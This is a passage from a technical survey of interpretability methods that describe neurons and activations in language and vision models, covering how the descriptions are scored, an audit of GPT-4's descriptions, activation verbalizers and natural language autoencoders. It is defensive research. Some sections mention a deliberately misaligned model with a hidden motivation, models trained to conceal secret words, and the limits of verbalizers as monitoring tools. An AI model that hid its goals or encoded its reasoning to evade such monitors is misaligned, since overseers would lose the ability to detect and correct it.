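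Choosing the photos that matter most for the correlation cut the cost to $0.72. SigLIP, a model that scores how well images match text, first estimated which photos fitted the description. Raters then saw 90 photos, sampled with a preference for those that strongly activated the neuron and probably fitted the description. To avoid biasing the result, the calculation gives less weight to photos that were more likely to be chosen, so a photo with 50 times its normal chance of selection counts for one fiftieth as much.

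The researchers used this procedure on 100 random neurons in a late layer of each of two networks to compare five methods. One of them, *INVERT*, chooses from the names of image classes and broader groups of classes. Another, from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), can describe a neuron as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", but for this comparison every description had to be a single concept. The table shows the average correlations when the labels came from human ratings alone.

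| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.09 |

All of these correlations are low, partly because of the test itself. Raters got about 13% of labels wrong, and a yes-or-no label cannot match an activation that varies in strength. But MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use large language models and had impressed people who looked at exemplars, did no better overall than methods that pick descriptions from a list. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the descriptions from these two methods fit the strongest activations too closely and vary more in quality from neuron to neuron. Of the five methods, only Linear Explanations was designed to fit the whole range of activations.

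The winner, Linear Explanations, also had two advantages. It comes from the same laboratory as the test, and it wrote its descriptions using SigLIP, which the test also used to choose the photos. Favouritism is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Describe-and-Dissect comes from that laboratory too and did not win. A later version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations*, again found that Linear Explanations did best and that the methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones.

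Longer descriptions score higher. When SigLIP replaced the raters, a version of Linear Explanations that uses class names scored 0.18 on ResNet-50 with one concept per neuron and 0.29 with an average of 4.4 concepts. A single phrase therefore leaves out much of what could be said about these neurons in ordinary words.

### Generated images and known answers

Researchers can generate images that fit a description instead of searching a dataset for them. *CoSy* (2024) uses an image generator to produce pictures of whatever the description names, then compares the neuron's activations on these pictures with its activations on ordinary photos. Its two scores are the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than an ordinary photo does, and a measure based on the difference between the neuron's average activations on the two sets. The tests of MAIA and SASC were similar.

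This test can show that inputs fitting a description tend to activate the neuron, which rating exemplars cannot. But like the generated images in Describe-and-Dissect, it is poor at exposing descriptions that are too narrow. The ordinary photos may also contain the described concept, although the test counts them as not fitting the description. *CoSy* therefore has to use scores that missing labels barely affect, and such scores fail the missing-labels test.

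Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of evidence so that each covers what the other misses. They would estimate precision from generated images and recall from human ratings of exemplars, then compute an F1 score from the two results.

Researchers can also test the method that writes the descriptions by running it on modules whose behaviour they already know. FIND, a benchmark that Schwettmann and colleagues published in 2023, provides functions with correct descriptions for this purpose, and researchers built artificial modules to test SASC and MAIA in the same way. Such tests can show that a method finds the right description when one exists, but they cannot show that its description of a real neuron is true, since the neuron may have no right description. Last-layer neurons are real, but they may differ from neurons in the middle of a network because training ties each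 last-layer neuron to a named class.

### Explain, simulate, score

For language models, another language model can take over the work of the raters. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Explain: GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate the neuron and writes a short description. The passages come as lists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. This is a heatmap over text with numbers in place of colours.
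2. Simulate: GPT-4 receives the description and some text without the activations, and predicts the neuron's activation for each token.
3. Score: a program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Correlation measures how well the predicted activations match the pattern of the real ones, regardless of scale. If the real activations for four tokens are 0, 0, 9 and 6, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 6 and 4, the score is a perfect 1.

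Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a more demanding score that the OpenAI researchers also defined. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the network runs, and measures how much the network's predictions of the next token change:

ablation score = 1 − (change caused by simulated activations) / (change caused by the neuron's average activation)

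If the simulated activations change the predictions by 0.02 and the constant average changes them by 0.10, the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A score of 0 means the description is no more useful than the average. The score takes a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute.

Most descriptions scored badly, with an average of about 0.15. OpenAI's shorter announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but most of these were "not very interesting". Scores were lower for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. Scores improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its description and revised it after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

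Bills and colleagues also tried changing the module to fit the description. They took a random direction in one layer, generated a description of it, adjusted the direction to increase its correlation with GPT-4's predictions, and repeated the last two steps. The resulting directions scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. Some directions may well be easier to describe than neurons, but the procedure optimised the same score used to evaluate it, so part of the gain may not carry over to other tests.

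### How the choice of passages flatters descriptions

The 0.8 scores came from a sample of ten passages, five of those that most activated the neuron and five chosen at random. The sample included highly activating passages because a neuron may be inactive on almost all ordinary text, so a small random sample would often contain no activity for the description to predict.

Mixing top passages with random ones makes broad descriptions look better than they are. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an example. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000" and "2001". The top passages all contain "2000", so the prediction is right for them. The mistake can affect the score only if at least one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does,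 the chance is about 0.5% (1 − 0.999⁵). The description will almost always get a perfect score, although its precision would be 0.5 on equal numbers of the two years.

Correlation passed both sanity tests when Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs uniformly. When they took half the inputs from the top activations, it detected the extra labels for only 60% of real neurons. A high score on such a sample shows that the description helps a simulator distinguish text that strongly activates the neuron from unrelated text. Testing whether the neuron ignores related text requires a sample that includes such text. Reweighting the inputs can remove the bias from oversampling strong activations, but it cannot make up for missing examples.

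### An audit of 300 top-scoring descriptions

Huang and colleagues then checked the descriptions that should have been the most reliable. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that had scored at least 0.8, which make up the top 0.6% of neurons in GPT-2 XL.

The researchers treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates positively on every string that fits it and on no others. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each in a sentence. To test recall, they searched a large text collection for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the description. In a manual check, more than 95% of the test sentences were valid, and the researchers removed incorrect and ambiguous ones.

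On average, the descriptions had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 score of 0.56. A neuron typically stayed inactive for about a third of the strings that fit its description, and about half of the strings that activated it did not fit the description. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0, so GPT-4's descriptions clearly contained some information about the neurons, but they were much worse than a score of 0.8 suggests.

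Counting any activation above zero is a strict standard, since a neuron may be faintly active on text that has little to do with its main role. But this strictness explains only a small part of the result, as fitting a separate threshold for each description raised the average F1 only to 0.60.

Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between GPT-4's score and F1 was −0.1, so a higher score did not go with a higher F1. The scores could still be informative across their full range, because all 300 neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, and a relationship could easily disappear within such a narrow band. But someone choosing among the highest-scoring descriptions cannot rely on the score to find the accurate ones.

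GPT-4 seems to have misread the exemplars in several ways. It described one neuron as responding to "days of the week", but the neuron was often inactive on days that did not follow the word "on", and consistently active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they did. The grammatical setting seems to have mattered as well as the day. GPT-4 described another neuron as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "negligible" and "drastic", and found similar activations for both. The neuron may respond to words for the size of a change, whether large or small.

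In a manual check of 100 descriptions with recall errors, at least six involved such opposites. Most of the errors came from text that had a clear theme unrelated to the description, as would be expected if the neurons had several meanings and GPT-4 had described only one. Descriptions of spelling and other aspects of form had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

### Swapping a neuron's activation

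Huang and colleagues also tested how the neurons affect the network's output. They used an interchange intervention, which gives a neuron the activation it had on a different input. They explain it with a neuron that supposedly represents years:

1. Run the network on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but set the neuron to the recorded activation. Everything else runs as usual.
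3. Check the answer.

Without the swap, the answer is 2024. If the neuron carries the year that the network uses for this task, the swap should change the answer to 2001. If the answer stays at 2024 or changes to something else, the neuron does not carry the year in a way that determines the answer.

This example only illustrates the method. The actual experiments covered six kinds of concept, such as numbers, verbs and places, which together accounted for 27% of GPT-4's descriptions. For each kind, the researchers used two tasks that GPT-2 XL could solve, such as converting miles to kilometres, choosing the tense of a verb or naming a country's capital. They built 256 pairs of inputs per task and measured how often a swap produced the expected answer.

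Information about a concept may be spread over many neurons, so they also swapped groups of neurons within a layer, and compared three ways of choosing the group:

| How they chose the neurons | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|
| At random | the baseline |
| By GPT-4's descriptions and their scores | about the same as random, except for numbers, where it was larger |
| By how closely activations followed the concept in the test sentences | much larger than with either of the others |

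Even for numbers, the neurons chosen by description had far less effect than those chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations tracked the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The layer therefore carried the information, but GPT-4's descriptions mostly failed to identify the neurons responsible. Using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit would work about as well as choosing at random.

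The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as its description implied. A successful swap would be strong evidence that a neuron carries a concept, but a failed swap is weaker evidence against the neuron's description. The researchers may have chosen the wrong task, or many neurons may share the information. If 200 neurons each carry a little information about the year, replacing one may change nothing, even if its description is right about what activates it.

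The descriptions were also never meant to cover a neuron's effects on the output. OpenAI had listed this gap among their limitations, with the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help count sentences, and its description would be the same in either case. Huang and colleagues went further and questioned whether ordinary language is precise enough to explain neurons at all.

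Tests of effects are still less common than tests of predicted activations. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists eleven studies that used correlation with a simulator's predictions and three that used interventions or steering. One of those three, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al., 2025), scores whether the effects of intervening on a sparse autoencoder feature are interpretable, and reports that this accounts for features that existing methods miss. A feature may affect the text in a recognisable way even when its inputs show no clear pattern.

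### Cheaper descriptions with higher scores

After the audit, researchers kept the basic procedure and improved the descriptions. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation Transluce, describes all 458,752 neurons in the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at about $0.046 per neuron. These neurons can also have negative activations, so the paper describes the strongest positive and negative activations separately.

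They put double braces around the most active tokens, instead of listing every token with a number, so that the describing model could read the exemplars more easily. More importantly, they generated many candidate descriptions and kept the one with the best simulation score. For one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments including "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The researchers then trained the describer on the winning descriptions so that it needed fewer attempts. With 50 candidates per neuron, it did as well as they estimated the untrained version would with 150.

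For comparison, one of the researchers used the same exemplars to describe 100 random neurons. The automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and the human ones 0.55. The system had an advantage because it chose the best of 25 descriptions per neuron, while the person tried about three. The person took about 3.6 minutes per neuron, which would be too slow for a whole model.

The 0.61 cannot be compared directly with the average of 0.15 for GPT-2 XL, because the models, texts and simulators were different. Choi and colleagues had trained their simulator to predict activations from descriptions like the ones it was scoring. When they scored the same descriptions with an ordinary language model instead, the averages fell by more than a third, to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones. They warn that a trained simulator may learn connections that make no sense to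 people, and then favour descriptions that people find less useful. Feldhus and Kopf raise a broader concern, that a high score may reflect the simulator's own ability to recognise patterns.

The test passages were also even more one-sided than those of Bills and colleagues, with 20 top passages for every 5 random ones. Choi and colleagues noticed the consequences when people started using the descriptions to investigate the model's mistakes. Some "bible" neurons were active on text unrelated to the Bible. The neurons that contributed most to a behaviour were sometimes much less active than in the exemplars, so their descriptions might not apply at those lower levels. The researchers also concluded that they needed to score precision, because someone who steers a model by editing neurons has to know about related contexts in which those neurons play no part.

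## Training language models to describe activations

All the descriptions tested so far were based on examples of what activated a neuron, so unrepresentative examples could make them inaccurate. Other researchers instead take activations from one network, called the target, and feed them directly to a language model, called a verbalizer, which writes about them.

Most verbalizers describe the whole list of numbers that a layer outputs at one position, rather than individual neurons. They describe what the list contains for that particular input, for example that the text so far is about Korean history.

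### From image features to sentences

*DeVil* (Dani, Rio-Torto et al., 2023) connects an image classifier to a language model without changing either. A language model converts each token of its prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. *DeVil* trains a small translation network to turn the image features at one position into ten such lists, and the language model continues from them as if they were the start of a prompt. For one photo, the features in the bottom left corner produced "pizza on a wooden table" when taken from the last convolutional layer, and "a plate of food at the table" when taken from a lower one.

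Sentences about single positions in a layer are expensive to collect, so the researchers trained the translation network on three million captioned photos from the web. The network learned to make each caption as likely as possible given the features averaged over the whole photo. To prepare it for single positions and layers, they left out random positions and whole layers during training. This raised the score of captions based on the last layer alone from 4.7 to 75.9 on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions. A user can also make a heatmap for a chosen word by computing its probability at every position.

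The people who wrote the captions were describing photos and knew nothing about the classifier. Pizzas are often on tables, so the words "wooden table" could come from patterns in the captions even if the features contained information only about the pizza.

### Patching an activation into a prompt

If the target is itself a language model, training may be unnecessary, because the model can already process its own activations. Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, take advantage of this:

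1. Run the target on a text and record the activation of one token at one layer.
2. Give a copy of the target a second prompt, with a placeholder and a question or unfinished sentence about it.
3. Replace the placeholder's activation with the recorded one.
4. Let the copy continue the text, and read the continuation as a description.

The swap is the same operation as in an interchange intervention, but it serves to produce a description rather than to test one.

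Patchscopes and SelfIE need no training data, but they are unreliable. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tested several verbalizers on questions about short texts, giving them only the activation of the last token. On a scale from 0 to 1, Patchscopes scored 0.03 and SelfIE 0.12 for activations from Llama-3.1-8B, while three earlier methods that train the verbalizer scored between 0.42 and 0.49.

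### Learning from questions with known answers

To train a verbalizer, researchers need activations whose contents they already know. LatentQA, a dataset and training method, gets them from conversations in which an instruction determines what the target model will do. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The verbalizer receives activations from the conversation and is asked how the assistant engages the user. The correct answer, that the assistant presents such paradoxes, follows from the instruction.

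*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) added yes-or-no classification questions to the training, along with the task of predicting the text around an activation, which needs no labels. These additions improved results on tasks unlike those in training. In one demonstration, the target model had learned to play *Taboo*, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named both the word, "tree", and the target's goal.

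An activation oracle has to combine the activation with its own processing. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives the rule. If r is what the oracle has computed at the placeholder after its second layer, and h is the activation to be explained, then r becomes

r + ‖r‖ × h / ‖h‖

where ‖r‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the two lists of numbers, treated as arrows. This gives h the same length as r, so that neither overwhelms the other. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends a stronger injection, activations from several layers and positions, and a better set of conversations.

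A verbalizer can be a different model from its target. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains a small adapter for each target model to translate that model's activations for a shared language model. The training used 469,000 examples of reconstructing a text from an activation and 950,000 question-answer pairs. In the paper's experiments, the adapter was essential for recovering facts about the particular input, while training the language model mainly taught it how to do the task.

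Verbalizers can also describe modules in general. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo et al., 2026) feeds a language model the direction of a single sparse autoencoder feature. The largest version was trained on 48,000 features with existing descriptions. For new features, its descriptions agreed with the existing ones in 52% to 81% of cases, depending on the test set. Versions that read later layers or used smaller models mostly did worse. The existing descriptions were based on the examples that activated each feature most strongly, so the verbalizer can learn mistakes in those descriptions even though it never sees the examples.

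| Method | Training material | Source of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeViL | 3 million photos | Captions from the web |
| Patchscopes, SelfIE | None | – |
| LatentQA | Conversations | The instruction that shaped the conversation |
| Activation oracles | The same, plus classification tasks and ordinary text | The instruction, labels and the text itself |
| SAEVerbalizer | 12,000 to 48,000 features | Descriptions inferred from the strongest examples |

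### Natural language autoencoders

In every trained method in the table, someone has to know or guess what an activation contains before training on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work mostly at Anthropic, wanted to train on activations whose contents nobody knew. They reasoned that a good description should contain enough information to rebuild the activation. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) therefore has two parts, both of which begin as copies of the target:

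- The activation verbalizer (AV) receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens.
- The activation reconstructor (AR), which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h, reads z and outputs an estimate of the activation, AR(z).

Training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. The researchers first scale the activations to a length of 1, so only their direction matters.

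Two untrained copies cannot do this. The verbalizer has never encountered an activation from a late layer where it expects a token, and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a "warm start":

1. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and record the target's activation at the last token.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each text, but not the activation, and describes the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next.
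3. The verbalizer learns to produce this description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description.

One text about arrests at the Korean court in 1519 broke off at "Annals of the Jos". Claude noted the formal historical style and the need to complete the name "Joseon Dynasty". Such descriptions are informed guesses about what the target represents. They also determine how the verbalizer writes, and it keeps using the short paragraphs of Claude's summaries throughout the later training.

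The second stage is reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from each. Explanations that lead to smaller errors get higher rewards, and training makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations like them. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to predict activations more accurately from the explanations. A penalty on large changes to the verbalizer's output helps keep the text readable.

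### Measuring the reconstruction

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Suppose that there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5).

| Activation | Squared distance from the mean | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.08 |
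| (0, 1) | 0.50 | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.50 | | 0.24 |

The FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.50 = 0.52. A perfect reconstructor would score 1, and one that always output the mean would score 0.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the score by about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

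FVE does not measure whether explanations are true or readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text even though their FVE rose. The researchers therefore checked whether the finished verbalizers had developed a hidden code. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

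They also tested whether the explanations revealed information that the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation. Results improved during training, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, the version for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. That version had a lower FVE than the versions for two smaller Claude models, but did best on four of the five tests. The targets differ too much for a clean comparison, but a higher FVE clearly doesn't always mean more informative text.

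### Editing an explanation

To test whether explanations relate to what the target does next, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Opus usually ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before Opus had written the second line, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit several times.

The researchers then edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the results:

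Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

They added this difference to the target's activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. At α = 0.5, the added part is half as long as the original activation. At that strength and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

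The test shows that the reconstructor can turn words into changes that affect the target in roughly the intended way. It provides less evidence about the verbalizer, because someone who guessed "rabbit" from the poem could have written a similar explanation by hand and made the same edit. The change might also make "mouse" more likely without affecting any plan.

In a second experiment, the prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered Opus with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. The edit did not name the answer, so this result is better evidence that the explanation captured something Opus used. But Opus's behaviour on this prompt depended on small details, and the researchers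 could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

### Whose knowledge the text contains

A verbalizer is a language model and can write plausible text about almost anything. Suppose the target reads a sentence about the United States, and the verbalizer correctly answers that the currency is the dollar. The target may have represented the dollar, or the activation may have contained only "United States" and the verbalizer added the currency from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested whether verbalizers add information in this way in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026). They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting the target's internal states but not by prompting alone.

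In the first test, Llama-3.1-8B received only the original text and the question, without activations, and correctly answered 64% of questions like the one about currencies. A LatentQA verbalizer built from the same model also averaged 64% using activations, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. Ministral-8B scored 68% from the text alone, compared with 61% for LatentQA and 27% for Patchscopes. Earlier papers had used these questions to evaluate verbalizers, but good results on them don't require privileged information.

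The verbalizer might in effect recover the input text from the activations and answer from that. To see whether this was possible, the researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct the text. Llama then answered from the reconstructions about as accurately as the LatentQA verbalizer on most sets of questions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* gives the same problem as a reason activation oracles are hard to evaluate.

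Next, Li and colleagues trained the target on biographies of invented people, to give it facts that the verbalizer could not have learned. In the first version, each person's facts fitted the associations of their name. In the second, the facts were shuffled among the people, and in the third, both the people and the facts were pure fantasy. They trained a new target on each version and used the same LatentQA verbalizer throughout.

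| Correct answers by the verbalizer | Facts fit the names | Shuffled facts | Fantasy facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 72% | 3% | 0% |
| Favourite board game | 42% | 1% | 0% |
| Favourite music | 33% | 6% | 0% |
| Favourite sport | 29% | 8% | 0% |

The fall from 72% to 3% suggests that the verbalizer was inferring the country from the name. When it was given activations from the target trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones.

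The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because a correct answer required the verbalizer to produce invented words it had never seen. The facts may also have been hard to find in the activations. In an easier version with at most ten possible answers per question, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

The researchers then taught the fantasy facts to the verbalizer instead, and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama that had never learned them. A faithful verbalizer should have failed completely, but this one gave the "correct" answer to 12% to 45% of the questions, depending on the topic. With so few possible answers, some of these would be lucky guesses, but guessing can't easily explain the higher figures, so at least some of the answers probably came from the verbalizer's own knowledge.

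### Evidence that the text follows the activation

Li and colleagues tested LatentQA and Patchscopes with models of about 8 billion parameters, so their results do not settle how NLAs behave. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave NLAs for four open models activations that no text had produced. They built them by arithmetic, for instance

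activation("king") − activation("man") + activation("woman")

If the verbalizer's text reflects the activation, it should mention "queen". Across about 30,000 such combinations, the expected word appeared in 80% to 87% of the texts, depending on the model, and the subtracted word almost never did. The expected word appeared even more often, in 91% to 95% of cases, when the text mentioned neither of the added words. This suggests that the verbalizer was not simply detecting "king" and "woman" and completing the analogy itself.

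The same researchers studied models trained to conceal a secret word in *Taboo*. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference to an NLA trained only on the original model. The NLA recovered the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models. The words must have come from the activations, because the NLA had never learned the secrets and the most informative positions came before the user's message, where the text contained no hints.

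Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) discovered the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other tools. Neither kind of auditor could see the training data that produced this motivation. But the NLA began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights contained traces of the motivation, and its explanations may have come from those traces rather than from the activations it received. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to discover the motivation, but it means the result does not show that each explanation describes its activation.

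Sometimes evidence from outside the model supports an explanation. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in other languages. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the only obvious clue, had appeared in the message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and later found such examples. They argue that an activation oracle would have been less useful because nobody would have thought to ask it about Russian. If someone had asked, the question itself could have led the oracle to mention Russian.

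### False claims in fluent explanations

NLAs often invent details. At the line break in the poem, the explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Readers can catch this kind of error by checking the text, which they can't do for a claim about what the target is planning. If many of the checkable claims are false, readers have reason to doubt the others too.

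The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 divide explanations into separate claims and compare each with the text. About 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about particular people, places or works and 24% of claims about other details. Many of the false claims were related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a real chronicle that the text did not mention.

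The researchers explained the last ten tokens of each text separately, and claims that appeared in several of the explanations were also more likely to be true. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking single claims. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

Anthropic therefore advises reading explanations for their themes and confirming anything important with another method. A repeated theme is useful evidence but not proof, because the verbalizer may make the same mistake at neighbouring positions.

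### Good reconstructions from false statements

If reconstruction made explanations truthful, reinforcement learning should correct a verbalizer that started out writing falsehoods. Denamganaï discusses a replication of Anthropic's method on Qwen2.5-7B that tested this. The researchers had Claude write false statements about each text for the warm start, and compared the resulting NLA with one that had a normal warm start.

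| End of training | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of variance explained | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged plausible | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The judge counted a claim as plausible if it was true of the text. The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, but one made only about a tenth as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also lowered the normal version's share of plausible claims, which was 21% after the warm start.

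One likely reason is that a few correct words are enough. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the text's last word correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which concerns the end of the text, still reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the subject in ways that the reconstructor learned to use.

Reinforcement learning did remove text that was useless for reconstruction. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every one of Claude's summaries, it disappeared from the explanations early in this training. So training for reconstruction rewards explanations that are informative to the reconstructor, whether or not they are true.

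The replication used a small, older model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic had used for that model. Anthropic's explanations for Opus 4.6 contained far more true claims, so the percentages do not apply to larger models. The argument against relying on FVE still applies, because the experiment shows that two NLAs can have nearly the same FVE and differ tenfold in accuracy.

### What a reader can recover

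Denamganaï proves a more general version of this point. Suppose that a verbalizer wrote "law" whenever it meant cooking and "cooking" whenever it meant law, and that the reconstructor swapped the words back before reading. If σ stands for the swap and σ⁻¹ for undoing it, the complete process is

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h))

The reconstruction and every score based on it stay the same, but a human reader would be misled every time. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore cannot guarantee that people will understand the text correctly. The proof does not show that training produces such codes, and Anthropic's tests with paraphrases and French translations suggest that its NLAs had not developed one to any great extent.

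Denamganaï then measured what readers could learn from the NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts and up to eight false versions of each, which changed one or two claims, for instance from "trademark" to "copyright". Another language model tried to pick out the true account after reading only the NLA's explanation. The wording of the accounts might give the answer away, so Denamganaï repeated the test with explanations from the wrong conversations and calculated

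gain = (score − score with wrong explanation) / (1 − score with wrong explanation)

For example, scores of 0.70 and 0.60 would give a gain of 0.10 / 0.40 = 25%. The actual gains were 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When the full conversation replaced the explanation, the gains were between 92% and 100%. An activation oracle for Gemma did no better than the NLA, gaining 19%, though Denamganaï gave it only a generic request to describe the text.

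This was a hard test for the NLAs. Each explanation came from a single activation near the end of the conversation, which may not preserve every detail, and the false accounts differed from the true ones in the kind of detail that Anthropic tells readers not to trust. On an easier test, where readers had to match an account to one of several conversations, the gains for Qwen were between 58% and 74% for readers with the explanation or the activation.

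Another of Denamganaï's tests is more troubling because the conversation alone could not show whether a hint in the prompt had caused the target's answer. To find out, Denamganaï ran the target on multiple-choice questions with the hint and again without it. A simple classifier could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and readers recovered little about its effect. The explanations thus left out information about the target's own processing, which is what people would most want a verbalizer to reveal.

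### Reducing invention

Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce fabricated answers by decoding the activation and answering the question in separate steps. Their verbalizer reconstructs the text that produced the activation without being given the question, and a separate model then answers the question using only this reconstruction. If the answer is wrong, a person can check whether the necessary fact was missing from the reconstruction.

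After learning to reproduce texts, the verbalizer writes eight candidates for each activation. A combined reward measures how well each candidate preserves the general meaning, specific details, and names and numbers. The verbalizer then learns from pairs of better and worse candidates. Training on the better candidates alone helped only slightly.

For activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the best version scored 0.62 on questions about the texts, compared with 0.49 for the strongest earlier method. The researchers also tested a version on one-sentence summaries of medical notes, a kind of text it had not been trained on:

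| Medical summaries | Earlier trained verbalizers | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Invented a patient's name | 87–99% | 10% |
| Gave the correct name | 1–9% | 3% |
| Gave the correct sex | 99–100% | 70% |
| Recovered the key finding | 1–4% | 12% |

The new method invents far fewer names mainly because it leaves names out. It identified the patient's sex no more accurately than a model that had seen neither the text nor the activation. Its reconstructions also became repetitive during the preference training. The share in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from under 1% to 28%.

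The method is also limited because it aims to recover the input text, which an auditor usually already has. A perfect reconstruction would contain no false claims about the text, but it would not reveal a hidden motive or the effect of a hint unless the text mentioned them.

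## Whether neurons have short descriptions at all

The methods for describing neurons all assume that neurons have short descriptions. When a description fails a test, either the method missed an accurate short description or none exists. GPT-4's poor descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons could have either cause. For several years, much of the field thought that many neurons had no short description, but three studies in late 2026 argued that most do.

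### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The best-known polysemantic neuron, described in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), is in GoogLeNet and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts similar findings from ResNet-50, where one neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, another to hedge mazes and toy terriers, and a third to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground.

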